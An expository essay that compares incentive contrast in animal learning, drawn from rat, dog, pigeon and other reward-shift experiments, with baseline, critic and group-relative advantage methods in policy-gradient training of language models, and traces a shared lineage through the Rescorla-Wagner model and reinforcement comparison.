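# Incentive contrast in animals and advantage-based credit in reinforcement learning

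## Reward measured against expectation: the question and its terms

Incentive contrast is an effect in animal learning in which an animal's response to a reward depends partly on how that reward compares with others the animal has had. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* (Riemer, Thompson and Burman, 2018) describes a classic runway study of this effect by the psychologist Leo Crespi. Rats that had learned to run down an alley for a large amount of food slowed down when the amount was cut, as one would expect with a smaller reward. However, they ran more slowly than rats that had never had more than the small amount, even though both groups were by then running for the same food.

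Engineers who train large language models use a similar comparison. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. An answer that scores 0.6 becomes less likely in future if the average is 0.8, but more likely if the average is 0.3.

In both cases the effect of a reward depends on how far it is from a reference level. Psychologists have studied contrast in animals for about a century. If the two cases are deeply similar, the animal results are evidence about the habits that this kind of training leaves in an AI system, but if they share only the subtraction of a reference level, those results are of little use for understanding language models.

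### Policies, rewards and updates

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines most of its vocabulary. A policy maps situations to actions, usually with probabilities, such as going left 70% of the time and right 30% in a given situation. A reward is a number that arrives after an action, and the learner aims to make the total as large as possible. Sutton and Barto count the reward as part of the environment even when an animal's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task and the learner must not be able to set it at will. For a language model, the situation is the text so far. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats each token (a word or a piece of one) that the model adds as an action.

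Behind the policy stand adjustable numbers, its parameters. In a language model these are the weights of the network. Many reinforcement learning methods first estimate what each action is worth and then pick the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient method changes the parameters directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. After each action the update is

change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

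or in symbols

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size (a small positive number), R for the reward, b for the baseline, and π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. In a task with several steps, R is the total reward that follows the action.

Moving the parameters along the gradient makes the action just taken more probable. Taking the logarithm amounts to dividing by the action's current probability, which compensates for common actions coming up for credit more often than rare ones. The sign of the bracket determines whether the parameters move along the gradient or against it, so a reward above the baseline makes the action more probable and a reward below it makes the action less probable.

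In the simplest textbook scheme, the policy has a numerical preference for each action and converts these preferences into probabilities. In this example, there are two actions, each with a probability of 50%, and the step size is 0.1. The learner tries one action and receives a reward of 4. With a baseline of 6, the update lowers that action's probability to about 45%. With a baseline of zero, the same reward raises it to about 60%. The baseline can therefore determine which way the policy moves on a single step. Over many steps it matters much less than this example suggests, because it also applies whenever the learner tries the other action, and on average the two effects cancel.

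A preference in this scheme is not an estimate of reward. Sutton and Barto point out that adding 1,000 to every preference changes nothing, since only the differences between preferences affect the choice. So a policy can strongly favour an action without any record of how much reward the action earned.

### Baseline, advantage, critic and group average

A baseline is a reference level that the update subtracts from the reward. The simplest is an average of past rewards. If the rewards so far were 2, 4 and 6, the baseline is 4, and a new reward of 5 counts as +1. In a simulation with ten actions, Sutton and Barto raised the typical reward from around 0 to around 4. This had no effect on a learner with an average-reward baseline, because the baseline rose with the rewards, but a learner without a baseline did much worse.

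The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the expected result in the same situation. Suppose that going left earns 8 on average, going right earns 4, and the policy picks each half the time. The expected result is 6, so left has an advantage of +2 and right has an advantage of −2. Once the policy goes left 90% of the time, the expected result is 7.6 and the advantage of going left falls to 0.4, although going left still earns 8. The expected result rises as the policy improves, so an action the policy already takes most of the time gets little further credit.

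In practice the expected result is unknown, so the training procedure has to estimate it. One way is to train a critic to predict reward from the situation and use its prediction as the baseline. The baseline can then be high where every action does well and low where every action does badly. For example, the critic might predict 0.9 for an easy question and 0.2 for a hard one. A correct answer, worth 1, then counts as +0.1 on the easy question and +0.8 on the hard one. The critic also learns from each result, so after the correct answer to the hard question, its prediction might move from 0.2 to 0.28.

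Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for predictors that update their estimate for one situation from their own estimates for the situations that follow. Wei and colleagues use it for any learned value predictor, regardless of how much the method relies on such estimates. The wider sense suits a comparison with animals better, because the important point in that comparison is that the expectation is learned.

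A critic for a language model is typically another network about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when the score arrives only at the end of the answer. For these reasons, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model in mathematics, replaced the critic with a group-relative baseline, the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt (64 in that paper). If three of four answers are right (scoring 1) and one is wrong (scoring 0), the average is 0.75, so each right answer counts as +0.25 and the wrong one as −0.75. The method then divides these figures by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43, which gives about +0.58 and −1.73. Every token in an answer receives that answer's figure.

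One variant leaves out the division. Another, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "leave-one-out", compares each answer only with the average of the other answers, so the same four scores yield +0.33 and −1. In all variants, a group with identical scores produces no update, because each answer counts as zero whether all four are right or all four are wrong.

Open-source developers largely stopped using critics after the group-relative method did well in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to Wei and colleagues, though interest in critics has since returned. Their own comparison, over more than 1,200 training runs, found neither method better overall. Critics mostly did better when each update used few samples, but group averages often matched or beat them as the number of samples grew. For the comparison with animals, the relevant difference is that a critic's reference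 level comes from earlier experience, while a group average comes from alternatives sampled at the same time. Psychologists make a similar distinction between two kinds of contrast.

### Contrast and the unshifted control

Successive contrast follows a change in reward. In successive negative contrast, an animal switched from a large to a small reward responds less than one that has only ever had the small reward. In successive positive contrast, an animal switched from a small to a large reward responds more than one that has only ever had the large reward. In simultaneous contrast, the response to one reward depends on another reward available in the same period. For example, a rat with access to both a strong and a weak sugar solution in one session might drink less of the weak one than a rat that has only the weak one.

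The match with the two sorts of baseline is only approximate. The rat in that session has tasted both solutions, but a language model has no access to the scores of the other answers in its group while it writes. The training procedure compares the scores after the model has finished all the answers.

Establishing successive contrast requires an unshifted control, a comparison group whose reward stays the same throughout the experiment. Suppose that rats run at 100 centimetres per second for ten pellets and slow to 60 after a cut to two. If control rats that have always had two pellets also run at 60, the experiment has shown only that rats run more slowly for less food. If the control rats run at 60 but the shifted rats slow to 40, the present reward cannot explain the gap, because both groups now get two pellets. Provided that the groups also match in age and days in the apparatus, the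 remaining difference is the larger reward that the shifted rats used to get.

A common procedure measures drinking instead of running. In the standard form described in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, one group of rats gets a 32% sucrose solution for five minutes on each of ten days and then a 4% solution for five days. The control group gets the 4% solution throughout. Contrast has occurred if the shifted rats drink less than the controls during some part of the last five days. Without that comparison, a response to the quality of the current reward can be mistaken for contrast. Riemer and colleagues gave dogs better or worse food in puzzle boards, with each dog serving as its own control, and found that the time dogs spent at the boards followed the quality of the food. Only their switching between boards showed contrast.

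### Signal, behaviour and disposition

The claim that animals and policy-gradient systems both measure reward against expectation can mean three different things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

The claim that reward is measured against expectation may refer to the learning signal, the quantity that drives learning. In a policy-gradient system, this signal is the reward minus the baseline. In theories of animal learning, the corresponding quantity is the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. The two expressions have the same form, but whether an animal's nervous system computes such a quantity is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

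The comparison may also be about behaviour during a reward shift. In that case, a policy-gradient learner whose reward suddenly falls should perform below a learner that has always had the small reward, as happens in rats. The form of the signal does not guarantee this. A reward below the baseline makes the current action less likely, but how far its probability falls, and whether it falls below the control's, depends on how quickly the baseline adjusts to the new reward and on what other actions are available. Similar behaviour also does not prove a similar signal. For example, a rat might drink less because it is searching for the better solution it had before.

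The statement may instead concern dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to act in a certain way, including in situations not met in training. A rat that drinks less for three days and then returns to the level of the controls has shown contrast, but the episode may have had no lasting effect on it. To find a disposition, an experimenter would have to test the rat later in different circumstances, for instance by offering it a choice between two foods that it had learned about beside different alternatives. The gap between training and later conduct is wider for a language model, because an ordinary user's conversation with a finished model involves no reward, baseline or update. Only the weights remain, and a long series of comparisons during training could have produced weights that implement no comparison. How a trained AI system will act is a question about dispositions, and evidence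 about signals or temporary dips in performance bears on it only indirectly.

### Three views of the likeness

One view is that animals and policy-gradient systems share a learning rule, in which both change in response to prediction error. In the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, for example, cues gain or lose strength in proportion to the error of their joint prediction. If so, contrast should appear in machines for much the same reason as in rats.

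A rival view attributes contrast to processes that are not in the update formula: an aversive emotion, a memory of the better reward, or a search for the missing food. Researchers disagree about which of these is at work. *Frustrative nonreward* presents frustration as a motivational force that can invigorate or suppress a response, while Riemer and colleagues thought that search explained their dogs' behavior better than frustration did.

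One could also doubt the similarity from the reinforcement learning side, on the ground that a baseline only reduces noise. Sutton and Barto prove that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action does not change the expected update and affects only how much individual updates vary around it. If that is all a baseline does, a policy trained with one should be no more inclined to judge outcomes by comparison than a policy that reached the same result more slowly without one.

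## What animals do when reward rises or falls

All three views have to fit the same observations of how animals behaved after an experimenter changed their reward. Most of these animals were rats. The effect of cutting a reward is well established in rats, but results are less consistent for increases in reward and for other species.

### The founding experiments

In 1928 the psychologist M. H. Elliott trained two groups of rats to run through a maze for food. One group got bran mash, which rats like very much, and the control group got sunflower seeds, which they like less. The bran-mash rats ran faster. According to Ormrod (2008), Elliott switched them to sunflower seeds on the tenth day, and they slowed down after discovering the change. Dachowski and Brazier report in *Consummatory incentive contrast* that they ended up slower than the controls and made more errors. Caring less about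 the food might explain the slower running, but the errors are odder because these rats had already been running the same maze for nine days.

In Tinklepaugh's experiment of the same year, a monkey's expectation came from something it had seen moments before, whereas Elliott's rats had formed theirs over nine days of training. As Papini (2014) describes in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, a rhesus monkey watched the experimenter put a piece of banana under one of two cups. A screen then briefly hid the cups, and on some trials the experimenter replaced the banana with a lettuce leaf while they were hidden. The monkeys found lettuce acceptable, though not very appealing. But a monkey that found lettuce where it had seen banana often refused to eat it and behaved aggressively towards the experimenter.

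Both experiments changed the kind of food, so the animals may have reacted partly to an unexpected taste. In runway experiments published in 1942, Leo Crespi varied the amount of a single food. In the comparison textbooks usually reproduce, some rats had been running for 256 small pellets, some for 16 and some for one, and Crespi then gave all of them 16. The rats switched from 256 pellets came to run slower than the rats that had been getting 16 all along, and the rats switched from one pellet came to run faster. Crespi named these results the depression effect and the elation effect. Di Lollo and Lumsden still used those terms in *The Crespi Effect* (1962), but later researchers mostly call them negative and positive contrast.

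*Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* reports that the slowing peaked around four to six trials after the cut in reward. One trial of delay is unavoidable in a runway, because a rat makes its first run after the cut before it has found the smaller reward. The rest suggests that the rats had to encounter the small reward several times before it had its full effect on their running.

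### The drop in drinking

Much of the later work measures drinking, partly because a rat tastes the new reward at its first lick. In the standard procedure, rats receive 32% sucrose for ten days and are then switched to 4%. On the first day of the weaker solution, they often drink only about half as much as the controls. They then recover gradually over three to five days.

In his review of mouse experiments, Alan Daniel describes two other outcomes that an experimenter has to rule out. The shifted animals may drop straight to the controls' level, or decline to it slowly as the old habit weakens.

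The rats also change what they do when they are not drinking. *Repeated successive contrast in consummatory behavior with repeated shifts in sucrose concentration* (Flaherty, Becker and Checke, 1983) recorded this behaviour in an open arena a little over a metre across, with the drinking tube on the wall. Before a cut in concentration, rats with the strong solution crossed fewer squares of the floor than rats with the weak one. After a cut, they crossed more squares than the controls and reared up against the walls more often, while licking less. These differences were reliable for the second and third of the three cuts, but not for the first. Flaherty and his co-authors attributed the missing first effect to chance, because the analysis included only eleven rats and earlier experiments of the same kind had found large effects on a first cut.

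### The dispute over positive contrast

After Crespi, other experimenters found the elation effect, also called positive contrast, harder to reproduce than the depression effect. Early reviewers of the field doubted that the elation effect was real, but Charles Flaherty judged it to be reliable in a 1982 review.

Much of the disagreement comes from ceiling effects. Suppose a rat can run at most 110 centimetres per second and control rats with the large reward already run at 105. Rats that have just moved up to the large reward can then beat the controls by at most 5 centimetres per second, a gap that ordinary variation between rats can easily hide. This limit doesn't apply after a cut in reward, because rats running for a small reward can still slow down a lot.

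Positive contrast is easier to find when control rats run below top speed, because rats whose reward has risen can then outrun them. Experimenters can slow rats in general by delivering the food some seconds after they reach the end of the runway. A long runway also helps, probably because control rats do not keep up their top speed over the whole distance. However, delay does not always produce positive contrast. Flaherty and colleagues cite a runway experiment by Goomas with a constant 15-second delay, in which positive contrast appeared on the second and third rises in reward but not on the next four.

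Their own data show a ceiling taking effect during an experiment. They divided twenty rats into four groups. One group always had 32% sucrose, one always had 4%, a third switched between the two solutions every day, and the fourth switched every two days. At first, rats switched from 4% to 32% licked more than the rats that always had 32%. This difference lasted for three rises in the group that switched daily and for two in the other. It then disappeared because the 32% controls had been licking more from day to day and caught up, while the shifted rats kept licking as vigorously as before.

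Practice cannot explain why the shifted rats licked more at first, because on any given day the controls had had more practice with the 32% solution. This is good evidence that positive contrast exists, but it does not show how much of the difference between responses to cuts and rises is due to the animals and how much to the limits of running and licking as measures.

### What changes the size of the drop

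Larger cuts produce larger drops, but the size of a cut can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Papini reports that in rats the ratio of the new reward to the old one determines whether contrast occurs, both in drinking and in working for food. On this account, cutting a sucrose solution from 32% to 4% should have a similar effect to cutting it from 16% to 2%, because each cut leaves one eighth of the old concentration. If a rat instead subtracted the concentration it expected from the one it received, the first cut would have twice the effect, since it removes 28 percentage points and the second removes 14. Subtraction is still compatible with the ratio result if the rat subtracts the value of the sucrose rather than its concentration, and that value rises less and less steeply with concentration, so that each halving of concentration removes about the same amount of value.

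When food is removed entirely, rats that have been running for a large reward usually give up sooner than rats that have been running for a small one. But when the reward is a solution they drink, rats used to a strong solution keep returning to the spout for longer than rats used to a weak one. How long an animal persists therefore depends on what it has to do for the reward as well as on the size of the cut.

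Contrast also depends on memory of the earlier reward, and it weakens when a long interval separates the two phases. It still occurs after 24 hours, the standard interval between the last session with the strong solution and the first with the weak one. Papini takes such results as evidence that short-lived after-effects, such as a lingering taste, do not explain contrast. These could carry over between trials that are seconds or minutes apart, but they would have faded by the next day.

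Flaherty and colleagues found that contrast in rats' drinking did not weaken with repeated cuts in reward. In one experiment, 24 rats in two groups went through two cycles with a week's rest in between. In each cycle, the shifted group had eight days of 32% sucrose followed by two days of 4%, and contrast was about the same both times. In the group that switched every day, contrast was as strong at the ninth cut as at the first.

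Flaherty and colleagues concluded from the nine cuts that five minutes with the strong solution was enough to return the rats' expectation to its highest level. A slow running average of past rewards could not rise that quickly. If the rats had come to expect the average of the two solutions, 18%, the drop to 4% would have been half as large as a drop from 32%, and contrast should have shrunk. If they had learned that weak days follow strong ones, contrast should have disappeared, because a weak day would have been no surprise.

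Results from runway experiments with repeated reward cuts, reviewed in the same paper, are more varied. Capaldi and Lynch found in 1967 that contrast did not return on a second cut in the number of food pellets, but other groups found that it did. In Goomas's experiment, contrast appeared on the first two cuts but on none of the next four. So although contrast persists over many cuts when animals drink sucrose, it may not do so in general.

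### Which animals show contrast

According to Riemer and colleagues, experimenters have found negative contrast in sheep, fallow deer, two species of opossum, starlings, honey bees and bumblebees, among other animals. The opossums went through much the same drinking procedure as rats, with four successive cuts from 32% to 4% sucrose. Their contrast grew with each successive cut, whereas in rats it stays about the same. Papini knows of no explanation for the difference.

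Human babies have also shown contrast with sucrose solutions. In another experiment, infants about three months old could kick to move a mobile attached to their legs. When the number of pieces in the mobile fell from ten to two, the infants cried and kicked more. They were reacting to a loss, but this is not negative contrast in the usual sense, because the response increased. Rats also sometimes respond more vigorously after a reward is cut.

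Evidence from dogs is mixed. In Riemer and colleagues' experiment, dogs showed contrast only in their switching between puzzle boards. They had just two trials with the better food before the reward fell, which may have been too few to produce a strong effect. In an earlier experiment that Papini describes, dogs that went from dried liver to ordinary dog pellets refused the food more often than controls whose food stayed the same. They also moved away from the experimenter and spent less time looking at the experimenter's face.

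Suchon, Weary and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *Effects of access to a well-resourced environment on dairy calf cognition and affective state*, trained 24 calves to walk to a bottle holding half a litre of milk, three times a day for three days. For the next five days the bottle held a tenth of a litre, and on each of those days the calves took longer to reach it as the trials went on. The experiment had no group that always received the small amount, because its purpose was to compare calves from plain and enriched housing. The enriched calves had already slowed down across trials on the last day of training, so the later slowing may have had nothing to do with the calves' memory of a larger reward.

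Contrast has been hard to show in mice, which is surprising because they are close relatives of rats and are used in so many laboratory experiments. The first report of contrast in mice, from 2000, used sessions of one to three hours because mice drink so little, and the effect lasted only one session. Daniel finds most of the later reports unconvincing. One team compared the shifted mice with their own earlier drinking but never with the unshifted controls. Judging by the graphs, the shifted mice drank more than the controls in one of the team's experiments. Daniel also knows of at least three unpublished attempts that failed.

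Daniel's own experiment followed the standard rat procedure with 64 male mice and four strengths of sucrose, from 2% to 32%. After the cut, the groups differed on only two days out of ten, and on both days the shifted mice drank more than the controls. The procedure clearly failed to produce contrast, but this is weaker evidence about mice in general. Before the cut, the mice had drunk similar amounts of all four solutions, although they learned to drink the two stronger ones faster. If they valued 32% sucrose little more than 4%, the cut was only a small loss to them. Daniel points out that sucrose intake in many strains of mice peaks at about 10%, and that such small animals may fill up quickly. *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* concludes that mice are a poor choice for studying the effect, which could be true even if they are capable of showing it.

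According to Papini's review, a failure to find contrast is informative when the animals clearly treated the two rewards differently before the cut and then adjusted to the smaller one without falling below the controls. If the two groups behaved alike both before and after the cut, the animals may never have distinguished between the rewards, and the experiment provides no evidence about contrast.

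Pigeons meet this standard. In Papini's own experiment, pigeons pecked a key ten times for food in one trial a day. They learned faster for 15 pellets than for one, so the amount mattered to them. But when Papini cut 15 pellets to one, their pecking adjusted without contrast. A pigeon's pecking after a cut depends on the absolute size of the earlier reward, not on the ratio that matters for rats.

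Starlings behaved differently from the pigeons. They ate mealworms from one of three cups for 15 trials, three a day and 90 minutes apart, and then found turkey crumbs, which they like less, in all three cups. They ate fewer crumbs and moved between the cups more than control birds that had only ever had crumbs, but they probed the old mealworm cup about as often as the controls did. The difference between the starlings and the pigeons may be due to the procedures rather than the species, because the pigeon experiment measured work for food and the starling experiment mainly measured eating.

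Similarly, rats drink less than controls after a cut in sucrose concentration, but they do not run more slowly than controls towards the sucrose.

Toads drink by absorbing water through the skin of their underside, and a thirsty toad will cross a runway to sit in a dish of water. In one experiment with one trial a day, the experimenters cut the toads' time in the water from 1,280 seconds to 80. The toads' approach and water uptake both adjusted to the smaller reward without contrast. Later experiments varied the salt content of the water instead and found a slight hint of contrast in water uptake, but it was too small to be statistically reliable. Goldfish have either adjusted gradually to a cut in reward or not adjusted at all. Pigeons, toads and goldfish all learn to work for rewards and respond differently to large and small ones, so the ability to learn from reward is not enough to produce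 contrast.

### Effects that last

In rats, an earlier large reward can still affect behavior after running speed has returned to the controls' level. *Reward magnitude shifts* reports a runway experiment in which some rats had a history of large rewards. After a cut, such rats soon run at the same speed as rats that have had only small rewards. But when the large reward came back, the rats that had received it before sped up faster, which showed that the two groups had learned different things even though they had been running at the same speed.

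A change in the kind of sweetener can suppress drinking for much longer than a change in concentration. In *Switching from sucrose to saccharin*, Rehn, Boakes and Dwyer (2023) gave 64 female rats one of four liquids for half an hour a day. Sixteen rats each got 10% sucrose, saccharin, water or maltodextrin, a carbohydrate that rats like although it is much less sweet than sugar. After ten sessions, all the rats got saccharin for twelve more. The rats switched from sucrose drank less saccharin in all twelve sessions than the rats that had been given it from the start, and the gap was still about 3 grams a session in the last two.

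Some of that gap reflects rats' wariness of new tastes rather than the loss of sucrose. Rats that had been drinking only water also drank less saccharin than the controls for the first ten sessions. Saccharin was equally new to the sucrose rats and the water rats, so comparing these two groups gives a fairer measure of the effect of sucrose. The sucrose rats drank less than the water rats, but the difference was statistically significant in only half of the two-session blocks. Experience with sucrose seems to have strengthened and prolonged an ordinary reluctance to drink something new.

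Rehn and colleagues also counted the licks in each burst of drinking, a common measure of how much a rat likes a taste. By this measure, the sucrose rats at first liked saccharin less than the controls did, but this difference faded much sooner than the difference in intake. Rehn and colleagues suspect that a learned taste aversion kept intake low after that, which would make this a different effect from the one that follows a cut in concentration.

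Another example comes from an earlier experiment in which Mitchell and Flaherty switched rats from a mixture of glucose and saccharin to glucose alone. The rats drank less than the controls in all eight sessions after the switch. A full account of contrast may therefore need more than one process, and a model in which drinking always recovers within a few days would fit only part of the evidence from rats.

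### What an explanation has to reproduce

The main pattern comes from rats after a change in the amount or concentration of one reward. An explanation of contrast, or a learning system that is supposed to behave like a rat, should reproduce four features of it:

- Undershoot: after a cut, responding falls below that of unshifted controls that receive the same reward.
- Recovery: the gap closes with further experience of the smaller reward, in about three to five days in the standard drinking procedure.
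- Dependence on shift size: a larger cut produces a larger undershoot, and the ratio of the new reward to the old one predicts the effect better than the absolute amounts do.
- Asymmetry: cuts produce contrast readily, while rises produce it mainly when the controls are responding well below their limit.

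## The case that animals and policy gradients share a learning rule

Policy-gradient training descends partly from psychological theories of how animals learn what to expect. People who think animals and policy gradients share a learning rule can therefore cite this history as well as the similarity between the formulas. They can trace one rule from experiments with rats, through the work of a few computer scientists in Massachusetts around 1980, to the methods engineers now use on language models. They can also look for the same rule in the brain.

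### The Rescorla-Wagner model and blocking

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their model in 1972. It describes how an animal learns that one event signals another, for example that a tone signals food. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of one cue, meaning how strongly it leads the animal to expect the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial. α is how noticeable the cue is, and β is how fast the animal learns about this kind of outcome. Both lie between 0 and 1. λ is the highest total strength that the outcome can support, so it is large for a large reward, smaller for a small one and zero when no reward comes. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which is the animal's total expectation. The bracketed term is therefore the prediction error. Cues gain strength when the outcome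 exceeds the expectation and lose strength when it falls short.

The sum matters because if each cue had its own error, any cue that regularly came before food would end up strong. Leon Kamin's experiments in the late 1960s were evidence against separate errors. Kamin first taught rats that a noise signalled an electric shock, then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When the light later came on alone, these rats showed little fear of it, but rats trained only with the noise and light together were clearly afraid. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because earlier learning about the noise blocks learning about the light.

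The formula reproduces blocking. Suppose that αβ is 0.25 for both cues and λ is 100. On the first trial with the noise alone, the error is 100 and the noise gains 25. On the second trial, the error is 75 and the noise gains about 19. After 16 trials, the noise has a strength of 99. When the light is added, with a strength of zero, the error is only 1, so the light gains 0.25. With further training, the light never gets beyond about 0.5, because the noise gains the other half of the remaining error. For rats that start with both cues, the first error is 100, each cue gains 25, and each ends up at 50. The light is then a hundred times stronger for these rats than for the first group, although the shock followed it just as reliably in both.

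Psychologists apply the same formula to food, but by itself it does not produce successive negative contrast. Suppose that a cue's strength, V, has reached 99 when λ falls from 100 to 12.5. V drops to about 77 on the first trial and 61 on the second, then continues towards 12.5 from above. An unshifted control has a V of 12.5 throughout, so the shifted animal's expectation is higher than the control's on every trial. If running speed followed V, the shifted animal would slow down gradually and never run more slowly than the controls. If prediction error explains why shifted animals do run more slowly, there must be a further step between the error and the animal's actions.

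### An engineering rule for adaptive networks

In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described a rule for circuits that learn to classify patterns. Each circuit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. After each example, the rule changes every active input's weight in proportion to the difference between the desired output and the actual sum. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that the Rescorla-Wagner model is the same rule. Its cue strengths are the weights, each input is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, λ is the desired output, and αβ is the step size.

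The match matters because the two rules arose from different problems. Rescorla and Wagner wanted to explain results such as blocking, while Widrow and Hoff wanted a circuit that reduced its errors as efficiently as possible. The engineering result gives the psychological model a rationale, since an animal that follows the rule moves step by step towards the best prediction that a weighted sum of its cues can give. Blocking then seems sensible, because a light that adds no information to the existing cues needs no weight.

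Sutton and Barto found the match while working on a University of Massachusetts project that the US Air Force began funding in 1977. The project was meant to explore the ideas of Harry Klopf, who argued that neurons pursue goals of their own and that organisms try to maximise certain internal quantities instead of keeping them in balance. The final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), treated the two rules as a single "Rescorla-Wagner/Widrow-Hoff predictor" and compared simulated networks with data on animal learning. In the first edition of their textbook (1998), Sutton and Barto recalled taking from Klopf the simple idea of a learning system that wants something and adapts its behaviour to get more of it. They had assumed that earlier researchers had studied this idea thoroughly, but found that hardly anyone had.

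A system with a goal must choose actions as well as make predictions. The Widrow-Hoff rule does not cover choosing actions because it requires someone to supply the desired output. A reward is less informative than a desired output. If a learner has a hundred possible actions and gets a score of 7.2 for the one it tried, the score does not show whether another action would have earned more.

### Reinforcement comparison

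Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis dealt with this problem, and the textbook repeats one of its arguments, which uses two tasks with two actions each. In the first task the actions succeed 10% and 20% of the time, and in the second 80% and 90%. A simple learner might take success as a sign that it chose correctly and failure as a sign that it should have chosen the other action. Such a learner keeps switching actions in the first task, where both usually fail, and can easily get stuck on the worse action in the second, where both usually succeed. In simulations of both tasks, a learner of this kind picked the better action only slightly more than half the time.

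The remedy is to subtract the average result from each result, which removes the difference in overall success rate between the tasks but keeps the difference between the actions. In the second task, a learner that tries both actions equally often succeeds 85% of the time. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a success then counts as +0.15 and a failure as −0.85. The action that succeeds 90% of the time averages +0.05, and the other averages −0.05. In the first task the average result is 0.15, and the better and worse actions again average +0.05 and −0.05.

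Sutton and Barto introduce the method, reinforcement comparison, by asking whether a reward of 5 is large or small. The learner cannot tell without a standard. They call this standard the reference reward, and it is the average-reward baseline under another name. As in the simplest policy-gradient scheme, the learner has a preference p for each action. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it makes two changes:

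p(a) ← p(a) + β(r − r̄)

r̄ ← r̄ + α(r − r̄)

Here r̄ is the reference reward, and α and β are separate step sizes, unrelated to the α and β of the Rescorla-Wagner model. With both set to 0.1 and a reference reward of 3, a reward of 5 raises the action's preference by 0.2 and the reference reward to 3.2. With a reference reward of 9, the same reward lowers the preference by 0.4 and the reference reward to 8.6. All the actions share one reference reward. A constant α gives recent rewards more weight, which helps because rewards tend to rise as the learner improves.

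The second equation is the Rescorla-Wagner formula for an animal with a single cue that is always present, such as the experimental chamber. The first equation uses the same error to change a tendency to act, a step the Rescorla-Wagner model lacks. An expectation stops falling when it reaches the new reward, but a preference keeps falling as long as rewards are below the reference level, so in principle it could fall further than the reward warrants.

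On average, reinforcement comparison makes the same update as a modern policy gradient, provided that the reference reward is accurate. An action's preference changes only when the learner takes that action, so its average change per step is

β × π(a) × (q(a) − r̄)

where π(a) is the action's probability and q(a) is its average reward. If r̄ equals the expected reward under the current policy, the bracket is the action's advantage. Apart from the step size, the whole expression is then the gradient of expected reward with respect to that preference.

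The condition matters. Suppose that going left earns 8 on average and going right earns 4, but the learner currently goes left only 10% of the time. Its expected reward is 4.4. If the reference reward is also 4.4, the preference for left rises on average by 0.36 times the step size, and the preference for right falls by the same amount. If the reference reward is zero, the preference for left rises by 0.8 times the step size and the preference for right by 3.6 times. The preference for the worse action rises more because the learner takes that action more often. Sutton and Barto raise this problem in an exercise and mention a common correction, multiplying each change by 1 − π(a). The modern formula contains that factor and also moves the other actions' preferences in the opposite direction. With both, an inaccurate reference reward no longer distorts the average update.

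According to Sutton and Barto, the earliest use of reinforcement comparison was perhaps in a 1981 paper they wrote with Peter Brouwer. Ronald Williams was among those who later refined the method, and his 1992 algorithm REINFORCE is the standard starting point for policy-gradient methods.

### From the reference reward to the advantage

Replacing the single reference reward with a critic gives an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the part of the system that holds the preferences. Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, set out the standard version of this actor-critic model for a task with immediate rewards:

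V ← V + α(r − V)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − V)

V is the critic's prediction for the current situation, and Q(a) is the actor's tendency to choose action a. Despite the letter, Q(a) is a preference here, not an estimate of reward. Mikhael and Bogacz describe the critic's equation as the standard Rescorla-Wagner rule. The actor's equation contains the same bracketed term, so one prediction error trains both the system's predictions and its choices. No other version of the shared-rule view matches the two fields more closely.

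Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson had built a system along these lines in 1983. It learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its only feedback was a signal when the pole fell, often long after the mistake that caused the fall. The critic therefore learned to predict failure from the current position of the pole and cart, and the actor could use changes in that prediction to detect immediately whether things were getting better or worse. In tasks of this kind, the prediction error is the reward just received, plus the prediction for the new situation, minus the prediction for the old one. If a critic gives a language model a 40% chance of solving a problem before it writes a certain line and a 70% chance afterwards, the error for that line is +0.3, even before any reward has arrived. When the critic's predictions are correct, the average error for an action equals its advantage.

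In 1987 Sutton and Barto brought these ideas back to psychology with a model of animal conditioning that differed only slightly from Sutton's critic. They argued that it fitted the animal data better than the Rescorla-Wagner model. Sutton (1988) then grouped the critic and several models of classical conditioning into one family, which he called temporal-difference methods because they learn from the difference between successive predictions.

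Training methods that use a critic descend most clearly from Rescorla and Wagner's model, because they keep its learned expectation. Methods that use a group-relative baseline lack this part, since the baseline is not learned.

### Dividing credit among cues

Even where there is a critic, blocking shows a limit to the correspondence. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the cues on a trial compete for a total strength of at most λ, so whatever strength one cue has already gained is unavailable to the others. A baseline instead subtracts one number for the whole situation. As Mikhael and Bogacz point out, V changes in the same way whichever action the learner takes, so it is an average for the situation, not a value for a particular action.

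The two schemes can give different results. Suppose that a noise always precedes a reward of 100, a tone never precedes a reward, and the two kinds of trial alternate. An experimenter then adds a light to the noise. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the light gains no associative strength, because the noise already predicts the full reward. A learner that compares each reward with its overall average, here 50, finds an excess of 50 on every trial with the light. Whatever it does while the light is on therefore gets credit for reward that the noise already predicts. A critic that adds up weights for the separate cues would avoid this mistake, since it is a Rescorla-Wagner learner.

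Similarly, in a language model's answer, a group-relative baseline gives every token the same credit, so a polite opening phrase in a correct answer gets as much as the decisive line of algebra. No rule withholds credit from the phrase when the algebra already accounts for the score. The phrase usually gains little overall because it also appears in wrong answers, where it loses the credit it gained. This cancellation depends on having many samples, whereas a rat in a blocking experiment does something closer to tracking how much of the reward each cue already predicts.

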